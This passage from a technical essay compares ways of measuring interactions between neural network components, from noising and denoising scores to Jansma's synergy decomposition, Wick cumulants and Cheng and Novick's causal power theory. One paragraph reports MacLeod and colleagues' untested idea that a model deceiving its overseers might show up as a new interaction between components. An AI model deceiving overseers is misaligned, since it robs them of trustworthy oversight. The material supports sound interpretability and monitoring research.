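Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T),

where M runs over the components in C and T runs over every subset of C with two or more members. The left side is the joint effect. The term xINT(T), called the cross-interaction, is whatever remains of T's joint effect after subtracting its members' separate effects and the cross-interactions of all smaller groups inside it. For a pair,

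xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅),

and for a group T of any size,

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R),

where R runs over all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself.

This decomposition is an identity, so no experiment on any network could refute it. A group of ten components has 1,013 cross-interaction terms, and the algebra does not guarantee that most of them are small.

Cross-interactions also affect the tests researchers use to confirm a finished circuit. In these tests, researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit, which amounts to noising one large group of components. The resulting score, called faithfulness, therefore includes every cross-interaction among those components.

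### The gates, and two opposite signs

Suppose two components, A and B, are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one, and the output is either 1 or 0. With an AND gate, noising either component lowers the output by 1, and so does noising both, so the interaction is −1 (1 = 1 + 1 − 1). With an OR gate, noising either component alone has no effect, but noising both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is +1 (1 = 0 + 0 + 1). The table adds two other circuits. In one, A and B each contribute ½ independently. In the other, B only copies A, and only B connects to the output.

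| Circuit | NIE of each | PIE of each | INT of each | xINT of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Each adds ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| B copies A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

INT and xINT have opposite signs for the same gate. INT is a component's effect with its partner present minus its effect with the partner absent. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define xINT as a correction to the sum of the separate effects, so the pairwise xINT is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed: the effect with the partner absent minus the effect with the partner present. A positive INT means that the rest of the network increases the component's effect, while a positive xINT means that each of two components has a larger effect when the other is absent.

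The copying circuit has the same xINT as the AND gate even though it contains no conjunction. A only passes something to B, so breaking the chain twice has no more effect than breaking it once. A researcher therefore can't tell from a negative xINT alone whether two components jointly produce an effect or just sit on the same path. The two circuits do differ in the INT column in this example, because restoring A alone switches on the copy but not the AND gate.

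### Three mutual backups

Pairwise tests can miss an interaction completely. Suppose any one of three components, A, B and C, is enough to produce the output. Noising one leaves two others working, and noising two leaves one. All three NIEs are zero, and every pairwise xINT is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Only noising all three lowers the output, so the three-way term is

xINT(A, B, C) = −Y(A,B,C) + [Y(A,B) + Y(A,C) + Y(B,C)] − [Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C)] + Y(∅) = −0 + 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

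A researcher who noised each head of GPT-2 small, and then every pair of heads, would not detect a trio of heads that back each other up. If four heads backed each other up, noising every triple would not reveal them either.

The sign of a three-way term is also harder to interpret. If the output requires all three components, each NIE is 1, each of the three pairwise terms is −1 and the three-way term is +1, so the joint effect is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The three-way term is +1 as well when the three components can all replace one another, so it can't distinguish the two cases, but the single and pairwise terms can.

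Denoising does detect the three backups, because the corrupted run turns them all off and restoring any one brings the output back. Each has a PIE of 1 and an INT of −1. From these values, a researcher can infer that each component has some substitute, but not which components can replace it.

Joint tests do better on the circuit (A AND B) OR D, where noising and denoising components one at a time finds only D. xINT(A, D) and xINT(B, D) are both +1, so pairwise tests identify A and B as parts of an alternative to D. But xINT(A, B) is zero, because D keeps the output on regardless of A and B. The AND between A and B appears only in the three-way term, which is −1. The full sum is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1.

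### Jansma's unique, redundant and synergistic effects

A cross-interaction is a single number, and it can be zero either because two components don't interact or because different kinds of interaction cancel out. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) instead gives each kind its own non-negative amount.

Jansma starts from the largest difference that an experimenter can make to the average output by setting a group of variables, while the other variables keep their usual distribution. For two variables, this maximum effect has four parts:

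- the redundant part, which is the smaller of the two variables' separate maximum effects;
- a unique part for each variable, which is the amount by which its own effect exceeds the redundant part;
- the synergistic part, which is whatever the pair can do beyond the other three.

If the output copies one input and the other is useless, all of the effect is unique to the copied input. An XOR output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each input is on half the time, all of the effect is synergistic.

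Results for AND and OR depend on how often the inputs are on. If each input is on independently with probability p, setting one input of an OR gate makes a difference only when the other is off, so its effect is 1 − p. Setting both has an effect of 1. The OR gate therefore has redundancy 1 − p and synergy p, while the AND gate has redundancy p and synergy 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the two gates have identical results.

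This conflicts with how interpretability researchers talk. In a noising experiment the other component starts out on, which corresponds to p = 1. Under Jansma's method, an OR gate is then entirely synergistic, because the experimenter has to turn off both inputs to change the output. Researchers would call two heads that behave this way redundant, which also makes sense, because either head alone can keep the output on.

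Defining redundancy as a minimum creates a more serious difficulty for networks. If A and B each add ½ to the output, the pair has an effect of 1. The method then gives ½ redundancy, ½ synergy and no unique effects, although the two contributions simply add. It would therefore detect interactions throughout a perfectly additive network. Jansma acknowledges that critics find this kind of measure too simple, and the framework allows other definitions of redundancy.

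A variant of the method for particular outcomes is more informative. Jansma illustrates it with yes-or-no gates. The experimenter starts with everything off, turns on different groups of components, and works out which groups are sufficient. For three components that back each other up, the variant returns each one as a separate sufficient cause. For a three-way AND, it returns all three together as one cause. For (A AND B) OR D, it returns two sufficient causes: A and B together, and D alone. This list is easier to read than the seven NIE and xINT terms for the same circuit.

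Jansma applied the average-effect version to input words, rather than internal components, in DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to rate sentiment. Jansma appended words to 25 openings such as "this movie is" and measured the change in the positivity score. "Horribly bad" showed strong redundancy, since either word makes the sentence negative. "Really bad" showed a strong effect unique to "bad". "Not bad" combined strong positive synergy with negative redundancy, because the model treats "not" and "bad" as negative when each appears alone. Jansma had to change the definition of redundancy to get these results, so that effects kept their signs. Jansma also hand-picked the phrases to illustrate the three categories, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a test.

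The number of categories grows fast as variables are added, because pairs can be redundant with single variables, with other pairs and so on. Two variables have 4 categories, three have 18 and four have 166. Jansma puts the limit at around five variables, partly because the results for larger groups become too hard to interpret.

### Cumulants and averages over many inputs

INT and xINT compare one clean prompt with one corrupted prompt, although researchers can average them over many pairs. In *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023) build the average into the definition. They explain the motivation in the Alignment Forum post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*.

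Their starting point is covariance. The average of a product XY equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of X and Y, so the covariance is what the separate averages leave unexplained. Cumulants extend this to products of more variables. MacLeod and colleagues replace the product with any function f, which could be a network's output as a function of two components' activations. The average interaction is then

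K(X, Y) = E[f with X and Y from the same input] − E[f with X and Y from separately drawn inputs].

A researcher can estimate the gap by running the network normally, running it again with the two activations taken from two unrelated inputs, and comparing the average outputs.

K depends both on the gate that combines the components and on whether the components tend to be active together. Suppose two components feed an AND gate and are always either both on or both off, with equal probability. Drawing their values together gives an average output of ½ and drawing them separately gives ¼, so K is +¼. For an OR gate, the averages are ½ and ¾, so K is −¼. If the components switch on and off independently, K is zero for both gates, even though each input's effect depends on the other.

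A related quantity, the generalised Wick product, measures the interaction at particular values x₀ and y₀ and doesn't vanish in this way. If X and Y are independent, it is

f(x₀, y₀) − E[f(x₀, Y)] − E[f(X, y₀)] + E[f(X, Y)],

which is the interaction contrast with averages in place of the corrupted values. (If they aren't independent, a further correction for their joint distribution enters.) With both components on, and each on half the time in the reference distribution, an AND gate gives 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = +¼ and an OR gate gives 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ = −¼. If the reference distribution always has both off, the values become +1 and −1, as for INT. The averaged version thus makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary corrupted prompt, but the researcher still has to choose the distribution.

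MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes little compute: ablate a whole set of heads and compare the result with the sum of the single ablations. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists, but doesn't show where. A match is weaker evidence that there are no interactions, because they can cancel. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both on, plus 1 if C or D is on. Noising all four lowers the output by 2, and the four single effects also sum to 2 (1 + 1 + 0 + 0), even though the set contains a pure AND with an xINT of −1 and a pure OR with an xINT of +1.

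### Using interactions instead of removing them

Noising mixes PIE with INT, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against subtracting INT and ranking components by what remains. As the gate table shows, ranking by NIE gives the inputs of an OR gate a score of zero, and ranking by PIE does the same to the inputs of an AND gate. The researchers report that each ranking gives lower ranks to a different group of heads in GPT-2 small. Only an exhaustive or recursive search over components would be guaranteed to control for all the interactions, and they consider that infeasible for current models.

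They would rather treat interactions as a useful tool of analysis, following Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Medical statisticians often regard mediated interaction as a nuisance because it makes direct and indirect effects harder to separate, but Ikram and VanderWeele reply that it can correspond to a real biological process. Acid reflux, for instance, damages the oesophagus. In their simplified account, the damage heals if the reflux stops and leads to cancer only if the reflux continues, so the effect is mediated interaction. Radiation damage to the gonads, by contrast, causes infertility even after the exposure has ended, which is pure mediation. Removing the interaction from the analysis would therefore hide the difference between reversible and irreversible damage.

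Clownfish are their most extreme case. All are born male, and one male in a group becomes female, so the group produces the female. Offspring require both her and a male. Neither has any effect on reproduction without the other, so the whole effect is interaction, and subtracting the interaction would leave nothing to study.

MacLeod and colleagues instead want to detect dangerous changes in a deployed model. Suppose a developer measures how much each component matters on carefully supervised data, and the numbers shift slightly after deployment. The developer would find it hard to tell whether the shift is dangerous. A new interaction between components would be a change in kind, not just in size, and they suggest that a model deceiving its overseers might show one. They offer this as a motivation for the mathematics and don't test it.

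Vaidvanathan and colleagues also claim that INT helps practitioners identify when they can trust single-component results without a combinatorial search. This is only partly true. In (A AND B) OR D, component A has an NIE, PIE and INT of zero, the same as a component that does nothing. D's INT of −1 shows that D has a substitute somewhere, but researchers still need joint tests to find A and B.

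## The view that conjunctive causes must be inferred through causal powers

Measuring an interaction as the gap between joint and separate effects assumes that the effects of unrelated causes add up. Novick and Cheng reject this assumption for effects that either happen or don't. Two unrelated causes will sometimes both succeed on the same occasion, but the effect can happen only once, so together they produce it less often than the sum of their separate effects. To know how much less often, a researcher has to estimate each cause's causal power, which is how strongly it produces the effect by itself. Causal power doesn't appear directly in the data.

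### Covariation, power and Cheng's combination of the two

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people learn what causes what. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, traces one side to David Hume, who held that people perceive events but not causal relations, so they must infer causes from which events occur together. Harold Kelley applied this idea to everyday explanation in 1967 and compared ordinary people to scientists. On his account, someone who wonders why Adam likes the smell of narcissus will check whether other people like it, whether Adam likes other flowers, and whether he has liked narcissus on other occasions.

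The probabilistic contrast model, which Novick and Cheng proposed in 1990, put numbers on such comparisons. For one candidate cause i and an effect e, the measure is

ΔP = P(e|i) − P(e|not-i),

and for two candidates it is the interaction contrast. In one of their stories, Adam has always liked narcissus, nobody else ever has, and everybody has always liked every other flower. The contrast for Adam and narcissus is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the model attributes his reaction to the combination.

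The model computes these contrasts over a focal set, the events that a person treats as relevant. This explains why people call a dropped cigarette the cause of a forest fire and oxygen merely an enabling condition. Every forest has oxygen, so in that focal set oxygen makes no difference to whether a fire starts. It does make a difference in other focal sets, such as chemistry laboratories, and a lit cigarette can't start a fire without it. Activation patching similarly misses any component whose activation is the same on both prompts.

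The flattened snakes show the problem with relying on covariation. Daffodils alone or school bells alone have almost no association with flattened snakes, but the two together pick out spring mornings, when flattened snakes are more common. If snakes lay flattened on 30% of spring school mornings and 2% of other occasions (invented figures), the interaction contrast would be 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.28, and the model would wrongly classify daffodils and bells as a conjunctive cause.

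The other view, which Cheng traces to Immanuel Kant, holds that people accept something as a cause only if they know of a power or mechanism by which it could produce the effect. For example, a rooster may crow before every sunrise, but people don't conclude that the crowing causes the sunrise, because they know of no way that sound could make the sun rise. Cheng objects that people have to learn about nearly all such powers, and this view doesn't explain how.

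She solved this by treating covariation as evidence of causal powers, which explain it. She compares covariation to Boyle's law, which describes how the pressure and volume of a gas vary together, and causal powers to the kinetic theory, which explains the law and its limits by the motion of unseen particles. People need to start only with the general assumption that some things produce or prevent others. They can then estimate each power from what they observe, and the estimate may be zero.

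She took the notion of power from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, author of *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989). For Cartwright, an aspirin has a capacity to relieve headaches, which it keeps from one situation to another even when something stops it from working. How often headaches go away after an aspirin depends partly on that capacity and partly on everything else that affects headaches.

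### The power of a single cause

To separate the two, Cheng divides the causes of e into the candidate i and a background of all other causes, known or unknown. She assumes that i and the background act independently, that the background can produce e but not prevent it, that a cause's power doesn't depend on how often the cause occurs, and that e never occurs without a cause.

Let q be the power of i to produce e, and let b be the probability that the background produces e. Without i, only the background can produce e, so P(e|not-i) = b. With i, the effect occurs if i produces it, the background produces it, or both do:

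P(e|i) = q + b − q·b

The last term keeps the cases where both succeed from counting twice. Subtracting b gives ΔP = q(1 − b), and therefore

q = ΔP / (1 − P(e|not-i)).

In words, the power is the share of cases without the effect in which adding the cause would bring it about. Suppose a drug gives a headache to half the people who wouldn't otherwise have one. Its power is 1/2, but ΔP depends on who takes it:

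| Headaches without the drug | Headaches with the drug | ΔP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |

The last row shows a ceiling effect. If everybody already has a headache, the drug has no opportunity to cause one, so the trial can't distinguish a harmful drug from a harmless one. Cheng once encountered this problem when a doctor tested her for food allergies by scratching her back in a grid and putting a different food on each scratch. Hives came up at every spot, but scratching alone also gave her hives. ΔP was therefore zero for every food, but the doctor rightly didn't conclude that all the foods were safe for her.

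A preventive cause works on cases where the effect would otherwise occur. If i prevents e with power p, then P(e|i) = b(1 − p), and

p = −ΔP / P(e|not-i).

Preventive power is undefined when the effect never occurs without i, as when a headache drug is tested on people who have no headaches. The meaning of a ΔP of zero therefore depends on how often the effect occurs without i. If it never does, i doesn't produce the effect but might prevent it. If it always does, i doesn't prevent the effect but might produce it. If it sometimes does, i neither produces nor prevents the effect.

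The derivation also requires the background causes to be equally common with and without i. If they aren't, ΔP contains an extra term:

ΔP = [1 − P(a|i)·q_a]·q_i + [P(a|i) − P(a|not-i)]·q_a,

where a is the background cause and q_a its power. Cheng's example is a study that finds more absent-mindedness among mothers who breast-feed. Breast-feeding may have nothing to do with it, because these mothers may also get up more often at night. Suppose 80% of them are short of sleep, against 40% of other mothers, and lack of sleep causes absent-mindedness with power 0.5. Breast-feeding then has a ΔP of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 even if its own power is zero. Without independent knowledge of the sleep figures, the equation has too many unknowns to solve. The snakes are a case of the same kind, since they are especially likely to sun themselves on the road on spring mornings.

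When the condition holds, nobody needs to know the background causes or their strengths. Cheng considers this important because an earlier version of her theory, following Cartwright and others, assessed each cause while holding the other causes constant. That requires knowing the other causes first, so it is hard to see how anyone could discover their first cause. An ablation experiment meets the condition easily, because the researcher can run the same prompts with and without the component.

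### The power of a combination

Novick and Cheng extended the theory to pairs of causes in 2004. A conjunctive cause is usually not a separate thing that an observer can see. Oxygen and a struck match are both observable, but their combination shows itself only if more matches light than the two would account for separately. The theory therefore needs a prediction of what i and j would do together without interacting, and it rests on five assumptions:

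1. A power of its own represents the interaction of i and j, and it can operate only when both occur.
2. All causes, including the conjunctive one, influence e independently.
3. Unobserved causes can produce e but not prevent it.
4. The power of each cause is independent of how often the cause occurs.
5. e doesn't occur unless something causes it.

Suppose i and j each produce e. If they don't interact, e fails to occur only when i, j and the background all fail to produce it. Independent probabilities multiply, so the expected probability of e is

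E = 1 − (1 − q_i)(1 − q_j)(1 − b),

where b is now the probability of e when both i and j are absent.

Novick and Cheng illustrate this with two admissions officers at a college, each of whom thinks the other isn't involved. From 100 equally qualified applicants, each officer admits 50 at random. About 25 applicants receive two offers and about 25 receive none, so the college should expect to admit 75, rather than the 100 given by adding the two effects.

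The main example has nine individuals who recover fully between treatments. None shows the effect untreated, six show it after i, and three show it after j, so the powers are 2/3 and 1/3. If the causes act independently, j works on a third of the six who respond to i and a third of the three who don't, which is two of the six and one of the three. Given both causes, seven individuals show the effect, which matches the formula's prediction of 1 − (1/3)(2/3) = 7/9. The interaction contrast is 7/9 − 2/3 − 1/3 + 0 = −2/9, which implies that i and j interact to prevent the effect. If all nine had shown it, the contrast would have been zero, although the two causes together would have affected two individuals whom neither was expected to affect.

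In practice the powers have to come from observed frequencies. For i, the right comparison is between i alone and neither cause. If j were present throughout, the conjunctive cause would come and go with i, and its influence would count as part of i's own power. The same goes for j. Putting these estimates into the formula for E gives

1 − E = P(not-e|i,not-j) · P(not-e|not-i,j) / P(not-e|not-i,not-j).

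In a larger version of their example, Novick and Cheng have 90 individuals, of whom 9 show the effect with neither cause, 63 with i alone and 36 with j alone. The shares without the effect are therefore 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. If the causes don't interact, the expected share without the effect when both are present, 1 − E, is 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.2, so 72 of the 90 should show the effect. Dividing by 0.9 keeps the background causes from being counted twice.

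If more than this show it, the pair has generative conjunctive power, which is the excess divided by the room left for it:

q_ij = (P(e|i,j) − E) / (1 − E).

If fewer show it, the pair has preventive power, the shortfall divided by what there was to prevent:

p_ij = (E − P(e|i,j)) / E.

If the separate causes are expected to produce the effect in seven of nine individuals and all nine show it, the combination has a generative power of (2/9)/(2/9) = 1, because it works on everyone the separate causes miss. If only five show it, the combination has a preventive power of 2/7. Both powers are probabilities with a concrete meaning, which an interaction contrast lacks. A simple contrast ΔP stays between −1 and +1, but an interaction contrast can reach −2 or +2, and Novick and Cheng see no way to relate such a number to events in the world.

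A ceiling effect can also hide a conjunctive cause. Suppose the effect always occurs when i, j or both are present, and never occurs when neither is. Then E is 1, so p_ij is zero and q_ij is 0/0, which is undefined. This means that i and j don't interact to prevent the effect, but we can't tell whether they interact to produce it. The interaction contrast is −1, which would wrongly indicate a preventive interaction.

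C. I. Bliss had derived the same expected outcomes in a 1939 paper on poisons applied jointly, though Novick and Cheng didn't know this when they developed their theory. They weren't aware of anyone who had estimated a power for the combination itself.

### Why preventive causes need another formula

Suppose all nine individuals show the effect untreated, i prevents it in six, and j prevents it in three. If i and j act independently, the expected probability of the effect with both present is (1/3)(2/3) = 2/9. The interaction contrast is then 2/9 − 1/3 − 2/3 + 1 = +2/9, which wrongly implies that i and j interact to produce the effect, although they act independently and each prevents it.

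The probabilities multiply for the cases that no cause has touched. When causes produce e, those are the cases without e, and when causes prevent it, they are the cases with e. One formula can't do both jobs. If "i fails and j fails" describes the cases without the effect, then the cases with it are those where i succeeds or j succeeds, and the probability of an "or" isn't a product. Novick and Cheng therefore use a separate prediction for each combination of causes:

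| What i and j do alone | Expected probability of e without an interaction |
|---|---|
| Both produce e | 1 − (1 − q_i)(1 − q_j)(1 − b) |
| Both prevent e | b(1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) |
| i prevents e, j produces it | [1 − (1 − q_j)(1 − b)](1 − p_i) |

For the mixed case, they suggest a high school basketball game, where snow keeps people at home and a winning record draws them in. Suppose 2/3 of people would attend anyway, snow keeps half of them away, and the record attracts a third of those who wouldn't otherwise come. The record raises attendance to 7/9 and the snow halves it, so we should expect 7/18 if there is no interaction.

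In each of the three cases, the pair may either produce or prevent the effect, which makes six cases in all. In two of them, a simple cause prevents e and the combination produces it, so the order matters: the prevention may or may not also apply to what the combination produces. Novick and Cheng normally assume that it doesn't, by analogy with a medicine that cures an existing disease and then has no further influence. The alternative is a suppressant, such as the drugs that people with HIV take continuously, which would also act on new occurrences of the effect.

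The two assumptions can give very different answers. In the story about Adam, narcissus completely prevents other people from liking the smell, but Adam likes it. If prevention comes first, the combination of Adam and narcissus has a generative power of 1. If narcissus were a constant suppressant, Adam couldn't like the smell either, and the story would be impossible. Most participants attributed his liking to the combination, which is some evidence that the first assumption describes human reasoning. A researcher studying a neural network wouldn't need to choose a default, because the layers run in a fixed order and the researcher can check whether a suppressing component comes before or after the place where two others combine.

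### Glymour's noisy-OR network and causal invariance

The philosopher Clark Glymour showed in 1998 that Cheng's theory is equivalent to a particular kind of Bayesian network. This is a causal diagram rather than a neural network: each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In Glymour's reading, the number attached to an arrow is a causal power. Liljeholm (2015), in *How multiple causes combine*, gives the rule for a background cause b and a candidate cause c as

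P(e|b, c) = w_B·b + w_C·c − w_B·w_C·b·c,

where b and c are 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent, and the two w's are the powers. With both causes present, this is the equation from which Cheng derived q.

This rule is called noisy-OR. Each input that is on has a certain probability, its causal power, of producing the effect, and the effect occurs if at least one input produces it. If all the powers are 1, the rule becomes an ordinary OR gate. A conjunctive cause adds a node that is on only when inputs i and j are both on, with its own arrow to the effect.

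Glymour's version makes it easier to see how much comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. An experiment with two causes yields four probabilities, and the diagram has four powers to fit to them, one each for the background, i, j and the pair. Novick and Cheng acknowledge that no pattern of data can rule out their default version of the theory. A conjunctive power of 0.4 is thus a measurement only if independent causes combine as a noisy-OR, which the four probabilities alone can't confirm.

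The main argument for the noisy-OR is that it keeps a cause's power constant when the background changes, an assumption Cheng's group later called causal invariance. The drug in the table above raises the rate of headaches from 0 to 1/2 in one group and from 1/3 to 2/3 in another. Comparing ΔP would suggest that the drug does less in the second group, but under causal invariance it has the same power, 1/2, in both. If the rate in the second group rose from 1/3 to 5/6 instead, ΔP would be 1/2 in both groups, but the drug's power would be 1/2 in the first and 3/4 in the second, so something about the second group would have to interact with the drug.

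Invariance is therefore a default assumption, which a person gives up when a cause's power changes. The change is a reason to look for a missing factor or add a conjunctive cause. Human judgments mostly followed this pattern in Novick and Cheng's experiments and in Liljeholm and Cheng's 2007 work.

### The critics of 2005

P. A. White argued in *Psychological Review* that the theory leaves out what people understand about causes. When a toddler drops a plate on a hard floor, the floor has the power to break it, the plate has a liability to break, and dropping it is the releasing condition. In White's view, the theory could at most give a probability for all three together.

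Cheng and Novick replied in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning* that the roles follow from observable facts. The floor's hardness and the plate's fragility are lasting properties, while the drop is a passing event. Once the theory has identified the properties that matter, such as the plate's fragility rather than its colour, an observer can assign the roles. This answers the charge that the theory and the roles are incompatible, but none of the formulas uses the information that distinguishes a power from a releasing condition.

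White also doubted that the theory could test a releasing condition, such as whether a drug's side effect comes from swallowing it. Comparing people who take a pill with people who take nothing would not separate the effect of swallowing from the effect of the drug. Cheng and Novick agree, and recommend varying the two separately with medicated pills and placebos. If the side effect occurs only when someone swallows a medicated pill, swallowing and medicine may be a conjunctive cause, or it may be enough for the medicine to reach the bloodstream by any route. If injecting the medicine doesn't produce the side effect, its presence in the blood isn't enough. If the injection does produce it, and there is no information about other ways of giving the medicine, the question stays open, and Cheng and Novick think no theory of causal learning could answer it.

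This problem would arise in a network whenever two components contribute to an intermediate result. Ablating the components might make them look like a conjunctive cause of the output, even though the output depends only on the intermediate result. To tell whether it does, a researcher would have to set that result directly, as the injection does.

A third dispute concerned how common a cause is. White cited experiments in which people gave more weight to a common factor than to a rarer one that covaried more strongly with the effect. Cheng and Novick reply that the participants answered a different question. Causal strength is how often a cause produces the effect when it is present. Attribution is how much of the effect's actual occurrence is due to the cause, which they compute as

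P(c)·q_c / P(e).

Suppose one cause is present 10% of the time and has power 0.9, while another is present 80% of the time and has power 0.3. The rare cause is stronger but produces the effect in only 9% of all cases, while the common one produces it in 24%. For the same reason, a component that matters greatly on a few prompts can get a low average ablation score.

Christian Luhmann and Woo-kyoung Ahn objected to treating causal powers as probabilities. They argued that anyone who believes the world is deterministic must assign a fully specified cause a power of 0 or 1. A value such as 0.5 would mean that one of the theory's assumptions had failed, for instance because an unknown factor interacts with the cause.

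Cheng and Novick replied with an example about beetles. Suppose dried orange peel always repels beetles and no other peel does, but someone tests whether citrus peel repels them, using three oranges, three lemons and three apples. This hypothesis is too broad, so citrus peel works in only three of six cases and has a power of 0.5, even though nothing random has happened. They report that Luhmann and Ahn would call this confounding, because citrus peel and orange peel occur together. But orange peel is a kind of citrus peel, not a second cause alongside it. Entering both into Cheng's equation counts the same oranges twice and gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, although the observed rate is 0.5.

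The reply shows that intermediate powers are possible in a deterministic world, but the power it describes isn't a stable capacity that citrus peel keeps from one setting to another. The 0.5 depends on the mix of fruit, and with five oranges and one lemon it would be 5/6. Cheng and Novick accept that such an estimate can fail in a new context, and regard the failure as useful because it leads people to better hypotheses. The problem is more pressing for neural networks, because a run on a fixed prompt is normally deterministic. Any intermediate power would therefore be an average over a set of prompts and could change with the set.

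### When the hidden causes interact

Luhmann and Ahn also called the theory's assumptions unrealistic, and its authors, Novick and Cheng, had already conceded much of this. They write that the assumption of independent influence from unobserved causes is "probably nearly always violated". For example, striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, and smoking causes lung cancer only in susceptible people. If estimating a causal power required this assumption to hold, hardly anyone could do it.

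Cheng and Novick argue that an estimate for a single cause is still useful if the hidden factors that interact with the cause are about as common in the new situation as in the old one and do not reverse its effect. Matches usually meet both conditions, because nearly every kitchen has oxygen and oxygen helps a match light. They call this estimate contextual power and consider it an acceptable second best. They also argue that people often have to act without knowing whether the context has changed. For example, a traveller will assume that soap kills germs in a new country, although something in the water there might interfere.

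Novick and Cheng hadn't systematically worked out what happens to conjunctive power when hidden causes interact with i or j, and they called such an analysis "much needed". They do show that the theory can go wrong in this case. If a hidden factor makes six of the nine individuals in the earlier example sensitive to i and immune to j, while the other three respond only to j, all nine show the effect when both causes are present. The theory predicts only seven if i and j act independently, so it assigns the pair a conjunctive power of 1, even though i and j each interact with the hidden factor and not with each other.

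Novick and Cheng conclude that a finding of independence deserves more trust than a finding of interaction. A finding of independence means that i and j don't interact directly or through a third factor, unless opposite influences happen to cancel, whereas a finding of interaction may be due to a third factor alone.

This could easily happen in a network, though Novick and Cheng don't discuss one. Suppose one attention head is enough to produce the right answer on two thirds of the prompts and another is enough on the remaining third, perhaps because the prompts are worded in two different ways. Over all the prompts, the heads have powers of 2/3 and 1/3, and the answer is always right when both are active. The theory would again assign them a conjunctive power of 1, even though neither head helps the other on any prompt.

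A researcher can detect this by comparing the same prompts across all four runs. Novick and Cheng require similar evidence for the medical version of the problem, where the same individuals must be observed under each cause and recover fully in between. Patients may not recover fully, but an ablation leaves a network's weights unchanged, so each run starts with the original network.

The third assumption, that no unobserved causes prevent the effect, is harder to satisfy because components outside a tested pair can lower the score for the right answer as well as raise it. When such preventive causes are present, the formula for a single cause underestimates its generative power. The expected joint outcome depends on the single powers, so any error in them also affects the estimate for the pair.

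Liljeholm points out another gap. Suppose X and Y each do nothing alone but produce the effect together. Under the conjunctive theory, people infer a third cause, the combination XY, and go on treating X, Y and XY as independent influences. But X acted differently with Y than it did alone, so it might also act differently with a new factor Z. The theory gives no measure of how uncertain people should be about what X and Z will do together.

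Liljeholm built a Bayesian model on the noisy-OR that gives a probability distribution over possible causal powers instead of a single estimate. A flatter distribution means more uncertainty. In her experiment, people became less certain about a cause if they had seen it only together with another cause, or if it interacted with another cause. The model reproduced the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. Finding that two components of a network interact should similarly make researchers less confident about how either will behave when they ablate a third.

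Novick and Cheng's method is intended for combinations that nobody can observe directly. They make an exception for cases where mixing two drugs creates a new compound, because a researcher can then test the compound as a simple cause without inferring a conjunctive power. A network may contain something similar, such as the neuron in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, which is active only when both words are present. A researcher who finds such a neuron can ablate or activate it directly.

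## The view that interactions should be read from the network's own computation

A researcher with a copy of a neural network can examine its computation directly. The weights determine what each component does with every possible input, including inputs it never receives in practice, so the researcher can find the step that combines two contributions and check whether it adds them or combines them in some other way. By contrast, someone who observes whether matches light has to infer the causal powers involved.

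Reading a network's weights could in principle reveal interactions that experiments miss. Ablating a backup head that is inactive on the clean prompt changes little, but the head has the same weights as when it is active, so reading them could reveal what would activate it. A ceiling effect can also keep an experiment from detecting a conjunction, but it doesn't change the weights.

### Three places where features combine

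The residual stream only adds, so contributions to it can interact only when a later layer reads the sum. In an MLP layer with ReLU units, each unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies ReLU to the total. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are features that are either 0 or 1. Whether a unit treats them as a conjunction depends on the bias:

| Unit | Neither on | One on | Both on | Interaction contrast |
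|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½) | 0 | ½ | 1½ | ½ |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last unit fires only when both features are on. But a real unit has many other inputs, and these act like changes to its bias. If a third input adds 1, the last unit behaves like the first and the conjunction disappears. A unit's weights and bias therefore aren't enough to determine whether two of its inputs form a conjunction. The researcher also has to know which combinations of values its inputs take.

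Attention scores are simpler in this respect. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens, which determines how much one token (the query) draws from another (the key). Before the softmax, the score is a product of two linear functions, one of each token's residual stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error that the features don't capture, and then multiply out. A query feature with activation a and direction u, together with a key feature with activation b and direction v, contributes

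a · b · (uᵀ W_QK v),

where W_QK is the product of the head's query and key weights. With activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is absent, it adds nothing. All such terms, including those with the bias and the error, sum exactly to the score, and other features can't change what this pair contributes. (If the layer normalises its input first, Kamath and colleagues use a linear approximation of that step.)

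A bilinear layer brings the same kind of product into the MLP. It applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry, so that one output is

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀQx, with Q = wvᵀ.

The entry in row i and column j of Q is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. If w picks out x₁ and v picks out x₂, the output is x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both are 1. Here too, the weight on a pair does not depend on the other inputs' values.

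### A negation circuit in a bilinear layer

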